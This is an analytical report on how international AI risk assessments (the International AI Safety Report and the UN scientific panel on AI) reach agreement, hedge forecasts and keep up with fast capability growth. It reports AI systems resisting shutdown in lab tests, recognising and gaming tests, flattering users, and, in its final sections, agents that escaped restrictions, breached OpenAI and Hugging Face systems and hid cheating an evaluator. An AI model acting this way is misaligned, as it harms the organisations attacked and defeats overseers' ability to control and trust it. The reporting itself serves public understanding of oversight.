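Suppose the yearly report, published two months after its cut-off, correctly stated that AI systems could complete one-hour tasks at the cut-off. Six months after publication, the best systems would already be completing tasks two to four times as long. By the time the next report came out, they would be completing tasks of four to eleven hours.

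The last row of the table adds four months to the gap between cut-off and publication, to match the IPCC's physical science volume. Four more months could double the error in a yearly AI report, though they hardly matter for a climate report that stays in use for seven years. Publishing the AI report twice a year would help more than shortening the gap, which is only two months without the added four, but experts would have half as long to write and review each report.

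The growth may be faster than the panel's range suggests. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known measurements of this kind. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which would mean growth of nearly 28 times over 14 months. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%. Estimates published later in the spring put the doubling time closer to four months.

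METR's headline number is the length of task that a system completes half the time, and few employers would accept that failure rate from a worker. The tasks are mostly in software and have clear criteria for success, so progress on them may be weak evidence of progress on messier work. METR also warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and the strongest system it had tested had already reached that level. The measure therefore cannot show whether the trend has continued for the newest systems.

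Not every finding in an AI report goes out of date this quickly. An explanation of why a safety test can mislead may hold for years, while a list of tasks that AI systems can't do may be wrong within months. Authors can keep a report useful for longer by stating how fast an ability is growing as well as its current level, as the UN AI panel did. A minister's adviser who reads the report a year later can then roughly estimate the new level, assuming the trend continued.

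## How the International AI Safety Report settles its text

The *International AI Safety Report* can come out quickly partly because its chair, Yoshua Bengio, has the final say over the text and no government has to agree to it. Governments asked for the report at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government said when it announced the report's rules that they were inspired by best practice at bodies like the IPCC, but the rules leave out the IPCC's line-by-line approval.

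### The chair's powers

Under rules the UK government published in February 2024, Bengio settles the wording, decides what the report covers, and chooses the writers and a group of senior advisers. The Expert Advisory Panel comments on drafts. Each country at the summit nominates a member, as do the EU and the UN. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, joined later.

Bengio presides over at least two panel meetings during the writing of a report. If members don't reach a consensus, he decides, and they then see a near-final version before choosing whether to add a note of dissent. A dissenter can therefore publish an objection but can't delay the report.

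This gives one person a lot of power, and the UK government chose him. The UK's AI Security Institute also runs the secretariat, together with Mila, the Quebec institute where Bengio works. The secretariat coordinates the edits made after the panel comments. Bengio has written that the UK agreed to give the scientists "complete independence". Outsiders have to take this partly on trust, as they do with the private meetings of the ozone technology panel.

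Both full editions, however, state that the experts who wrote them had full discretion over the content as a group. A disclaimer in the first, which the UK government published in January 2025, states that the report does not represent the chair's views. Bengio's authority seems to be mainly a way to end arguments, though outsiders can't tell how often he has used it.

### What changed after the first report

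The 2024 rules applied only to the interim report and the first full report, and they called for a review before any further reports. Up to July 2025, the log on the UK government's web page for the rules shows an updated list of panel members but no revision to the rules.

The practice changed after the interim report, however. The organisers also took comments from companies and civil society groups, as Computer Weekly had reported they would. For the second full report, outside specialists reviewed early drafts before anyone on the panel saw a combined draft. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the panel's contribution as "technical feedback only", and its outline of the process doesn't mention any attempt to bring the panel's members to consensus. As described, this is a smaller role than the panel had in 2024.

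Bengio also narrowed the report's scope. The 2026 report covers "emerging risks" from the most capable AI systems and no longer has sections on bias, privacy, copyright or the environment. The team consulted widely about this change and wanted the report to complement the work of the UN AI panel, on which Bengio also serves. At the IPCC, governments would have had to agree on such a change in a plenary.

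### The publication record

| Publication | Date | Countries with a nominee on the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | 17 May 2024 | 30 |
| First full report | 29 January 2025 | 30 |
| First Key Update, on capabilities and risks | October 2025 | 30 |
| Second Key Update, on safeguards and risk management | November 2025 | 30 |
| Second full report | 3 February 2026 | 29 |

techUK's *DSIT releases the interim International Scientific Report* gives the exact date of the first publication. The original plan was to publish the full report in the last quarter of 2024, so it came out only about a month late.

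Even so, the report was out of date when it appeared. The writers finished on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI then announced test results for a new model, o3. Bengio added a "Chair's note" at the front, saying that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning, which many experts, including himself, had thought out of reach until recently. He wrote that people should read the risk assessments with this in mind. Because he could write in his own name, he could add late evidence without asking nearly a hundred experts to revise their text.

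The team introduced Key Updates for a similar reason. In the foreword to the first one, Bengio writes that AI is moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace", and that significant changes sometimes happen within weeks (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*).

The updates seem to have received a lighter review than the full reports. The lists of contributors in the first update and the second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) use the same words to describe the panel's role, which was to give technical feedback. The October update thanks five outside researchers for comments, while the 2026 report acknowledges 30 civil society organisations, 18 companies and dozens of informal reviewers.

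The lighter review doesn't seem to have made the evidence much fresher at publication. One of the main results in the October update, on a very hard exam for AI systems, dates from August. The 2026 report used evidence published before December 2025 and came out in early February, so the gap was about two months in both cases. Policymakers benefited because they got new material in October and November instead of waiting until February.

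### How the 2026 report hedges

The International AI Safety Report handles uncertainty differently from one finding to the next. On jobs, it says that some economists expect new jobs to offset the losses, while others think automation could significantly reduce employment and wages. On whether people could lose control of AI, it says flatly that current systems lack the capabilities to pose such a risk, but are improving in relevant areas.

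#### Progress to 2030

The International AI Safety Report says that by 2030, AI progress could plausibly slow or stop, continue at its current rate, or "accelerate dramatically". It illustrates this wide range with four scenarios from the OECD.

| Progress | What AI systems could do in 2030 | What might cause this |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Quickly do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help | Larger training runs stop paying off, or investment drops |
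| Slows | Work as useful assistants on computer tasks, without robustly learning new skills | New methods only partly overcome current weaknesses |
| Continues | Do many professional tasks that take people a month, under high-level direction | Computing power, data and methods keep improving |
| Accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks | AI increasingly helps to develop AI |

This forecast could hardly turn out wrong, because the authors call all four scenarios plausible, give no probability for any of them, and say there is little expert consensus on which is most likely. A minister deciding how much to spend on retraining workers can't tell whether the experts give the last scenario a 2% or a 40% chance.

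Still, this is much better than the hydrologists' agreed flood range of 20 to 200 cm, because the International AI Safety Report keeps the possibilities separate and explains what would lead to each. The minister could at least watch for those causes. The report also includes the most dramatic outcome, which the IPCC's 2007 sea-level team left out.

Bengio's (2024) *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* described the split among experts more directly. Some thought a slowdown was "by far most likely", while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. Neither this report nor the 2026 one said how many experts held each view.

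No member of the advisory panel could veto a stronger sentence, so a unanimity rule can't explain the wide range. The range may reflect how much the experts disagree. Bengio may also have preferred wording that everyone could accept, but a chair who wants broad support can hedge under any rule.

#### An "if" that hides a choice

The authors are more specific about software, writing that if capabilities keep improving at their current rate, by 2030 AI systems will be able to complete well-defined programming tasks that would take an engineer several days. They start from tasks that take an engineer about 30 minutes, which the best systems completed 80% of the time, and assume that this length doubles every seven months, as it had on average for six years.

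The result depends heavily on what counts as the current rate. In the October update, the same team reported that the length of tasks AI systems could complete with a 50% success rate had grown from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year. This implies a doubling about every four and a half months, close to the estimates that other researchers published in spring 2026.

If the 30-minute figure was correct at the end of 2025, doubling every seven months would bring it to about 58 hours, or roughly seven working days, by the end of 2029. At the faster rate, it would reach close to 1,000 hours, about half a year's work.

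The authors had good reasons to use the slower rate. Six years of data are better evidence of a trend than one year. Over the past year, the length of task that systems completed 80% of the time had also grown from under 10 minutes to about 30, which fits a doubling every seven months. The authors also warn that the tests may overstate progress on real work. But they could have printed both results to show readers how much the forecast depends on the choice of rate.

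The report put the length of tasks that AI systems complete half the time at just over two hours, a figure that was also out of date on publication. Five days earlier, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* had estimated 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. With METR's later correction, that estimate would still be over four hours.

#### A forecast that someone could check

The report does give some probabilities, mostly from surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute. One question was whether AI could soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The report prints the answers of two groups that disagreed. AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20%, while superforecasters, who have a good record of predicting many kinds of events, gave 8%.

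Another survey concerned FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Experts saw a 50% chance that AI systems would solve 55% of its undergraduate-level problems by 2027, and 75% by 2030.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). A system that solves nearly all of the hardest problems can presumably solve well over 75% of the undergraduate ones, so AI seems to have passed the experts' median forecast for 2030 about four years early.

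The forecast was probably much too cautious. The comparison isn't exact, because a median forecast should turn out too low half the time and Epoch corrected many of the problems in June 2026. Negotiation can't explain the caution, because the number is a median of individual answers that the experts didn't have to agree on.

This mistake gives readers a reason to think the same experts' other forecasts about AI capabilities may be too low. Readers can't learn anything similar from the four scenarios, because almost any outcome in 2030 will fit one of them.

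### Recorded dissent

The interim report ends with a single page headed "Differing views", containing two notes from Ireland. Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025) reports that Ciarán Seoighe, the panel's Irish member, described his role in the later full report as a conduit to Ireland's AI experts. If he worked the same way on the interim report, the notes may reflect other people's views as well as his own.

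Neither full report has a section for dissent, although panel members could ask for a footnote. The experts wrote in January 2025 that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", and the 2026 team also acknowledges differences among contributors. Some of these differences, such as the one about jobs, appear in the main text, but the text usually attributes them to "some experts" or "others", so readers can't tell whether one panel member or half the field holds a view.

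### The choice of authors and sources

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticises the first full report from the perspective of system safety, which studies how accidents arise from the way people, organisations and machines work together. The paper calls the report's main conclusions comprehensive and informative, but objects that its part on reducing risks is mostly about technical methods. It also argues that reliability and safety are different. For example, a program that screens job applicants could apply the same unfair rule every time without ever malfunctioning.

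The 2026 report partly addresses this. The chapter "Technical approaches to risk management" is now called "Risk management" and includes sections on institutional problems and on how society can withstand harm from AI. However, the team dropped the separate section on bias, which would have covered the unfair screening program.

Bengio has warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and several of the report's writers work for organisations that focus on risks from AI, such as Apollo Research and SaferAI. But he also appointed Sayash Kapoor as a writer and Arvind Narayanan as a senior adviser, computer scientists known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread slowly. Their presence is some evidence that Bengio did not choose only people who agree with him, although an adviser has less influence on the text than its writers.

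The list of contributors gives each writer's employer. Members of the ozone technology panel publish individual declarations, which give readers more information about possible conflicts of interest.

The 2024 rules allow the report to use work that hasn't been peer reviewed, on the grounds that the field is moving too fast to rely only on reviewed sources, but any source used must be of high quality. The IPCC's glacier error shows the danger of relying on unreviewed work, and many of the unreviewed sources on AI come from companies with products to sell.

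But excluding these sources would remove much of the evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. That evidence comes from the AI companies' own security analyses, because the companies can see how people use their systems. The 2026 report attributes the finding to those companies in the same sentence and marks references from AI companies with an asterisk. This doesn't make the evidence more reliable, but it lets readers give it less weight. Waiting for journals to review every source would also have left the report much more out of date, because the subject moves so fast.

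### Who backed it

The United States nominated a Commerce Department official to the panel for both the interim report and the first full one, and the UK government's list from July 2025 still included an American nominee. By February 2026, the list no longer included the United States but still included China. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) count nominees from 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD.

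Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to put its name to the final version. It isn't clear whether American officials disliked the contents or were pulling back from international bodies, as they had with the IPCC a month earlier.

The report has an advisory panel with nominees from countries and international organisations, but a government that nominates someone has not accepted the findings. China, for instance, could reject any sentence in the report without contradicting itself. Every full edition carries a disclaimer that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. Journalists often describe the report as "backed" by governments, which can therefore mislead. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) uses the word more carefully, to say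 that the advisory panel backs the report.

The American departure therefore changed very little in the text. American officials had helped block the summary of the Global Environment Outlook, but here they could only take their country's name off a list. American academics still helped to write the 2026 report, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed it.

The loss is more likely to affect what happens after publication. Panel members are supposed to share and promote the findings in their own countries, and nobody now has that job in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

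## How the UN scientific panel on AI agrees, and what it has published

The UN AI panel has published no rule for what happens when its 40 members can't agree. Its two co-chairs are there to facilitate, whereas the chair of the International AI Safety Report can settle the text when that report's advisers disagree. The UN panel still produced a report within four months of its first meeting, and a brief on a serious AI incident less than ten weeks after the incident became public.

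### What governments kept for themselves

The General Assembly founded the panel on 26 August 2025 with resolution 79/325. Governments had agreed on the idea a year earlier in the Global Digital Compact, a broad agreement on digital technology. They found it harder to agree on their own role in the panel's work, which developing and richer countries saw differently. Under the final arrangement, governments choose the experts and receive the reports, but they cannot edit the text.

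The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy and the panel presents its findings. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, Yoshua Bengio said at the report's launch that the panel and the dialogue are separate because truth gets distorted when it mixes with people's preferences. He gave the "political wrangling" over IPCC summaries as an example. People who had seen that wrangling had advised the panel to keep science and policy apart.

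The Dialogue also gives a government that dislikes a finding another place to argue. As under the ozone treaty, the government can oppose the policy that might follow from the finding instead of fighting over its wording. The comparison is limited because the parties to the ozone treaty can tighten binding controls, whereas the Dialogue cannot regulate anything.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel, according to the United Nations. The Secretary-General picked 40, taking account of expertise, region, gender and governments' nominations, with no more than two from any country. The Assembly had adopted the resolution without a vote, but it approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States nevertheless has two members on the panel, as do China and Germany.

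Governments can still influence what the panel studies. Its members wrote in their report that they would take the outcomes of the Dialogue into account and were ready for "new tasks as set by Member States". A government that can't change the panel's answers may be able to take up its time with other questions.

### The missing rule

The United Nations explains in its FAQ that the panel can set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. The FAQ doesn't specify how many members must support a finding, whether one member can block it, or where a dissenter can record an objection. The resolution and the panel's own account of how it worked, at the back of the report, don't specify these rules either.

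The closest thing to a rule on agreement is the disclaimer at the front of the report, as published by the United Nations. According to the disclaimer, the members are in "broad, but not unilateral, agreement with the findings", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous".

All 40 members are named as authors, but this "broad consensus" commits them only to supporting the report in general. Any of them can reject a particular sentence without contradicting what they signed, so an official who quotes the report's warning about cyberattacks can't tell how many members agree with it.

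An advantage of this standard is that someone who dislikes one sentence can let it pass and still sign the report, so they should have less reason to hold out for weaker wording. It is unclear whether the standard worked this way, because one of the co-chairs has described the process quite differently.

### Six weeks of writing

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | The General Assembly founds the panel |
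| 25 September–31 October 2025 | Candidates apply |
| February 2026 | The Assembly appoints the members |
| 3 March 2026 | The panel meets for the first time and elects its co-chairs |
| May 2026 | Date of the newest figures in the report |
| 1 July 2026 | Preliminary Report |
| 6–7 July 2026 | First Global Dialogue, in Geneva |
| 21 September 2026 | First thematic brief |
| May 2027 | Next annual report due, for the second Dialogue, in New York |

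Finding the experts for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI took longer than writing its *Preliminary Report*. More than six months passed between the resolution and the panel's first meeting, and just under four months between that meeting and publication. The report's page summarises it and gives the date of the next report.

The members say they worked for about three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, said they wrote the text in about a month and a half. It is 58 pages long and cites 386 sources.

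Three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting, and answered to the panel on matters of substance. Nine staff from other UN bodies, including UNESCO and the UN human rights office, served as rapporteurs. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund gave money or help in kind. All three countries have nationals on the panel, but so do 34 others.

The panel doesn't mention any outside review of the draft. It calls the report a basis for "wider consultation with external experts", which suggests the consultation will come after publication. The IPCC and the International AI Safety Report both get outside comments on drafts before publishing.

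Some passages in the United Nations report show the lack of review:

- The summary credits automated laboratories with a more than tenfold increase in "the speed of materials discovery". The chapters say only that these laboratories produced data more than ten times as fast, which is not the same as finding ten times as many materials.
- The summary compares the jobs of 2018 with those of 1945 and concludes that over 60% were new. The chapter on the economy compares 2018 with 1940 and makes clear that the figure, about 60%, is for the United States.
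- The main text presents a forecast of about 1.2% a year by 2030 as AI's contribution to productivity. A footnote gives the same 1.2% as total productivity growth, whatever its cause, in which case AI's share would be smaller.

None of these mistakes is very serious, but a reviewer with a few weeks would probably have caught them. They make AI sound more useful than the sources warrant, which shows that a hurried report can overstate as well as understate. In its defense, the panel called the report preliminary and promised to revise it.

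### A floor or a centre?

At the launch, Ressa told journalists that the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She said that when 40 scientists from different backgrounds have to agree, they "build toward the center" rather than drift towards the most alarming claim. The most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, she said, and everything in the report had passed that test, so it was "the minimum we all agree on".

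This is an unusually frank description of consensus by someone who has just taken part in it. It seems to describe two different rules: reporting the minimum that everyone accepts, and reporting the centre of the group. In the earlier example of nine experts, the first rule would give "possible" and the second "likely". If all 40 had agreed on everything, they would not have needed a disclaimer saying that members need not endorse every point.

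Ressa also assumes that the minimum is less alarming than what members believe, which is probably right for warnings. But such a rule also weakens hopeful claims, so a member who thinks AI will transform medicine might call the report a floor too.

The co-chairs described the risks more strongly than the report does. In the press release by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), Ressa called the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" too high. Bengio said that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". The summary states only that the gap between AI's abilities and ways of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

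That is evidence that the text is weaker than the views of Bengio and Ressa, who were both publicly worried about AI long before they joined the panel, but we can't infer the views of the other 38 members from it. If the typical member is less worried than those two, a milder text may represent the panel quite accurately.

Parts of the report read as stronger than a cautious minimum. The chapter on democracy calls the concentration of power, the erosion of shared knowledge and the fragmentation of shared reality "foundational threats to democratic society", without qualifying the claim with "may". The chapter on AI science describes the field as moving towards networks of agents "and, ultimately, self-improving systems".

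The second example is especially hard to reconcile with a cautious minimum, because researchers disagree so much about it. Bengio told the journalists that many scenarios were plausible, that progress could stall as early as the next month, and that he couldn't predict what would happen. He said the report "really hammers" this uncertainty. But its section on possible trajectories describes only one sequence, from early agents in the short term to self-improving ones and "exponential acceleration" in the long term. The section mentions shortages of energy and data as obstacles, but it doesn't describe a future in which progress stalls. The International AI Safety Report included a separate scenario for that possibility.

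### How the panel hedges

The UN AI panel has no calibrated language, so "may" and "likely" have no fixed meaning in its report. The hedging also varies by subject, as three of its findings show.

#### Loss of control

The members write that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents won't violate instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating. They add that AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down, but they make this claim only about "laboratory settings".

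The lack of a guarantee is less serious than it sounds, because science can't guarantee that a bridge will never collapse either. Engineers deal with this by estimating how likely a collapse is. The panel says that the danger exists and that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, but it doesn't estimate how likely a serious loss of control is, so readers can't tell whether its members consider one remote or quite likely.

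The panel limited its claim to laboratories, which matched the evidence it cited, but that limit was soon out of date. By September, Bengio was describing agents with misaligned goals "in a real system, not a laboratory".

#### Jobs

The panel hedges on employment by presenting conflicting results. Among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. In the section on gaps in the evidence, the members state that current research "does not allow a clear conclusion".

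This is a good hedge, because readers can see both results and why the panel won't choose between them. The members are less careful when they explain the difference, which they call evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That could be true, but two studies can also have different results because they covered different workers or used different methods, and a comparison between two countries can't rule that out.

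They treat forecasts for the whole economy similarly. Conservative estimates have AI adding less than 1% to productivity over ten years, while others have it raising output by 5–7%. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold, real wages fall sharply and workers' share of income drops towards zero. In one large survey, forecasters disagreed mostly about how the labour market would absorb AI, rather than how fast AI would improve. Knowing where forecasters disagree is more useful to a finance ministry than a single agreed number, because the ministry can then see what to watch.

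#### Elections

The panel discusses deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) and elections in two places, with very different degrees of certainty. In its overview of the evidence, it states without qualification that there are documented cases of AI-generated deepfakes "heavily" influencing elections. In a later box, it describes cloned voices telling people not to vote, and a presidential election that Romania's constitutional court annulled over digital interference, but says only that such cases "may point to a recurring pattern". It notes that the platform involved disputes part of the account, that legal arguments continue and that experts disagree about how much AI had to do with such cases.

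The box also cites an experiment in which an AI system trained to persuade shifted opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points. The panel notes that this happened in a laboratory, where people have agreed to take part and may have no distractions.

The careful version seems closer to the evidence, but a speechwriter who reads only the overview would see only the unqualified one. Different members probably drafted the two passages and nobody had time to reconcile them, which would also explain why the panel is bolder about democracy than about jobs.

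### The evidence dilemma

The members call the report's central idea an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. The panel took the idea from the International AI Safety Report.

The delay comes partly from research itself. Bengio pointed out that a study of AI's effect on jobs takes one or two years, so governments read about systems that companies have already replaced. Economists at bodies like the World Bank earned their reputation by waiting for solid data, but he thought this habit might not suit a technology that changes quickly.

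Evidence about AI can also get worse as the systems improve. The United Nations report gives several reasons. The strongest systems get nearly full marks on many older tests, so those tests can no longer distinguish between them. Some systems have memorised the answers from their training data. They may also recognise a test and behave differently, so a good result on a safety test could be worth less for a more capable system. Waiting may therefore help less than it would in medicine, where a longer trial usually gives a better answer.

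The members call the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". They suggest harder tests in realistic settings, methods for examining what happens inside a model, and monitoring of systems after release. All of these depend on access that AI companies now mostly control.

How much a government should worry about the dilemma depends on which mistakes it can undo. If harm from AI could be permanent and a premature law could be repealed, acting too early is the safer mistake. But laws are often hard to repeal, and one based on weak evidence may protect people from the wrong thing. The panel writes that mistakes with AI "are not always reversible", but doesn't compare the mistake of acting too early with that of acting too late. Bengio advised looking for decisions that would be sensible in any plausible scenario.

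#### Is it still not policy advice?

When journalists asked for recommendations at the launch, the co-chairs refused several times. One journalist asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio answered that making recommendations wasn't the panel's role, and later said that doing so would politicise the work. Ressa said that staying out of policy made the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

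The text follows the rule against policy prescription less closely. It describes agentic AI as a change that "demands action" and states that "legal incentives are needed" for companies to build safer systems. The chapter on democracy calls for regulating how AI systems influence people instead of regulating individual pieces of content, and describes this as the "most urgent governance shift required".

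A few of them also favour the UN. The members call a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between governments and AI developers, and write that a global fund proposed by the Secretary-General "may help". Both ideas could well be good, but the UN provides the panel's secretariat and proposed its members, so a sceptical government will not find the panel's support for UN projects very convincing.

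### The first thematic brief

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got past their restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No human directed the individual steps, and the agents tried to hide that they had cheated an evaluator.

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief on this incident by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, is dated 21 September. It was the only thematic brief on the panel's website at the end of the month.

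#### How fast it was

Hugging Face disclosed the breach 67 days before the panel published. OpenAI and METR published their reports on it 41 days after the disclosure, which left the panel 26 days to use them. Most of the delay therefore came from waiting for evidence, and changing how the panel reaches agreement would not have shortened that wait.

This is extremely fast for an international assessment. The IPCC's quickest recent report took 26 months. However, the brief covers only one event, and the panel relied on other people's investigations.

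The panel also published the brief as an "advance unedited version". It plans to post corrected versions at the same address and list the earlier ones. This is a sensible way to save time, since readers can check what has changed. However, a journalist who quoted the first version is unlikely to check again.

The date probably mattered as well. The brief came out as world leaders arrived in New York for the General Assembly, and the Preliminary Report had appeared five days before the Geneva meeting. The UN AI panel works towards meetings that will happen even if its members still disagree, whereas the IPCC's member governments can delay a report by refusing to agree on a schedule.

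#### What it claims

The brief distinguishes between a system that makes mistakes and one that pursues the wrong goal. Its main argument is that making a system more competent usually reduces ordinary mistakes, but can make things worse if the system's goal conflicts with what the user wants (quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*).

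If an agent does badly at bookkeeping because it misreads invoices, a more capable agent will misread fewer of them. But if training has taught it that altering the accounts is the easiest way to get a good score, a more capable agent may alter them in ways that are harder to detect. According to the brief, the OpenAI agents are a documented example of the second kind of failure.

In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio names three conditions that researchers have long thought could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He says all three were present this summer. The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

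The panel acknowledges a simpler "default interpretation", in which OpenAI neglected basic security and the remedy is to do it properly. But the panel is more worried that current training methods lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they are doing.

The July incident alone can't show which problem matters more. Better security might have contained these agents whatever their goals were, so someone who thinks good engineering is enough can cite the same facts. The panel answers that a more capable agent might understand the safeguards and plan around them. It bases this argument more on wider research and on reasoning about future systems than on the incident, and it separates the argument from what happened in July.

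#### What it declines to predict

The brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. The panel says this uncertainty is no reason to assume AI systems will stay controllable, and that stopping these agents doesn't show that people could stop more capable ones.

That is a fair reading of one incident, but a government deciding how much to spend on the problem needs some idea of how likely it is. The 40 experts could each have given a probability privately, as in the ice-sheet study, and the panel could have published the spread without agreeing on a single number. The 26 days might have been too short to do that well, although collecting 40 estimates takes less time than negotiating a paragraph among 40 people.

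The publicity was less cautious than the panel's own summary. On its website, the panel calls the incident a warning about "one possible route" to loss of control. In the press release, it wrote that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", and headlines used that phrase. Even when a panel hedges a brief throughout, most of its audience can come away with the strongest line in the press release.

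#### Did it arrive in time?

dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared on the day of the brief that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control". They must have drafted most of this declaration before they saw the published brief, so it is poor evidence that the brief changed anyone's mind. It does show that governments were considering the subject that week, and a more polished version of the brief in November might have had fewer readers.

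### Criticisms and replies

Tucker and colleagues are largely right to complain that the panel smooths over disagreement. The report describes disputes, for example about jobs and elections, but always among researchers elsewhere, never among the panel's own members. The panel's mandate is to document scientific "consensus and disagreements", and the disagreements it could most easily record are those among its own 40 scientists. Ressa would presumably reply that there were few. She said she was most surprised by how readily scientists from every region "arrived at the same place". National differences may have been few, but that doesn't explain why the most contested findings needed the most negotiation.

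Critics also say that the panel gives too much weight to catastrophic risk. This is truer of its publicity than of its report, most of which is about subjects such as languages, schools, farming, health and children's rights. The critics have a stronger argument in the panel's first brief, which is about loss of control. When the panel listed possible subjects for briefs in July, it included the environment, child safety and whether governance measures work, but not loss of control. However, it also said that it would address pressing issues as they arose, and the breach at Hugging Face was surely one. If the next few briefs are also about loss of control, the criticism will be harder to answer.

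The report also leaves out some potentially catastrophic dangers. The resolution limits the panel to civilian AI, so the report doesn't discuss autonomous weapons, and it treats the military aspects of chemical and biological threats as outside the panel's mandate.

The panel's dependence on AI developers for evidence is a more serious problem. Its box on the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model relies heavily on Anthropic's publications, along with an account by Mozilla, which used the model to find flaws in its Firefox browser. Anthropic gains if people believe that the model is powerful or that the company is handling it responsibly. The panel itself complains that government experts mostly see the test data developers choose to share. But unlike the International AI Safety Report, it doesn't mark company sources in its references, so readers have to work out for themselves which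 claims come from an interested party.

The brief is better in this respect because the panel could compare disclosures by two companies with METR's independent investigation. The companies also had different interests, since Hugging Face was the victim. But METR could investigate only because OpenAI let outsiders see what had happened. In his statement supporting the brief, the Secretary-General encouraged experts from leading AI companies to engage further with the panel's work. Their involvement should improve the panel's evidence but also make the panel more dependent on them.

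The members' interests are largely hidden from readers. According to the United Nations, members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. Unlike the ozone technology panel, the UN doesn't promise to publish these disclosures. Members have also promised not to take instructions from governments or anyone else, but that doesn't stop them from having financial interests, such as shares.

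Some members come from the private sector, and critics object that people employed by technology companies are assessing the industry. The report lists members by country, not employer, so readers of the section on market concentration can't see which members might gain or lose from it. The July press release called members "independent of any government, company or institution". That can't be literally true of a company employee, even one serving in a personal capacity.

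Excluding company researchers would also have a drawback, because companies hold much of the knowledge about the most capable systems. Employment isn't the only interest that matters. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, an organisation that works on safer AI, and Ressa co-founded the news site Rappler. The report discusses both AI safety and the finances of journalism. Both roles are public, so readers can take them into account, which they can't do with interests they don't know about.

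The last criticism is that the panel's agreed definition of AI leaves out people. Companies choose what a system learns from, what it is rewarded for and when to release it, but the definition doesn't mention them. It describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", and that infer from inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The second part closely follows a definition that OECD governments had already accepted, which may be how 40 people settled the wording so quickly.

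Elsewhere the panel is quite clear about the companies' role. It devotes a section to the few firms that build the most capable models, and writes that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable". But in places it again leaves out the makers. The members write that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", meaning exaggerated flattery, although companies caused this by training them on ratings from people who liked being agreed with. A regulator who wants chatbots to flatter less needs to know who decided how to train them.

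## Designs proposed for assessing frontier AI risk

Since 2023, researchers and technology executives have published several designs for an international body to assess the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. Most of the designs are based on the IPCC but leave out features expected to make an AI panel too slow or too political. They differ mainly in how much say governments would keep.

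Two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, proposed an International Panel on AI Safety (IPAIS) in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023). *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) then listed the panel's design principles. The proposal's co-authors included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic.

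*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, recommended two reports instead of one. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) set out an Oxford design in which governments would vote on the text. Robert Trager worked on both papers. In July 2026, Tucker and colleagues at Umeå University proposed five changes to the panel the UN had by then created.

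| Design | Who controls the text | How it handles disagreement | How often it reports | Developers' evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPAIS | Researchers | No rule | "Regularly" | Companies share it voluntarily, and the panel protects their secrets |
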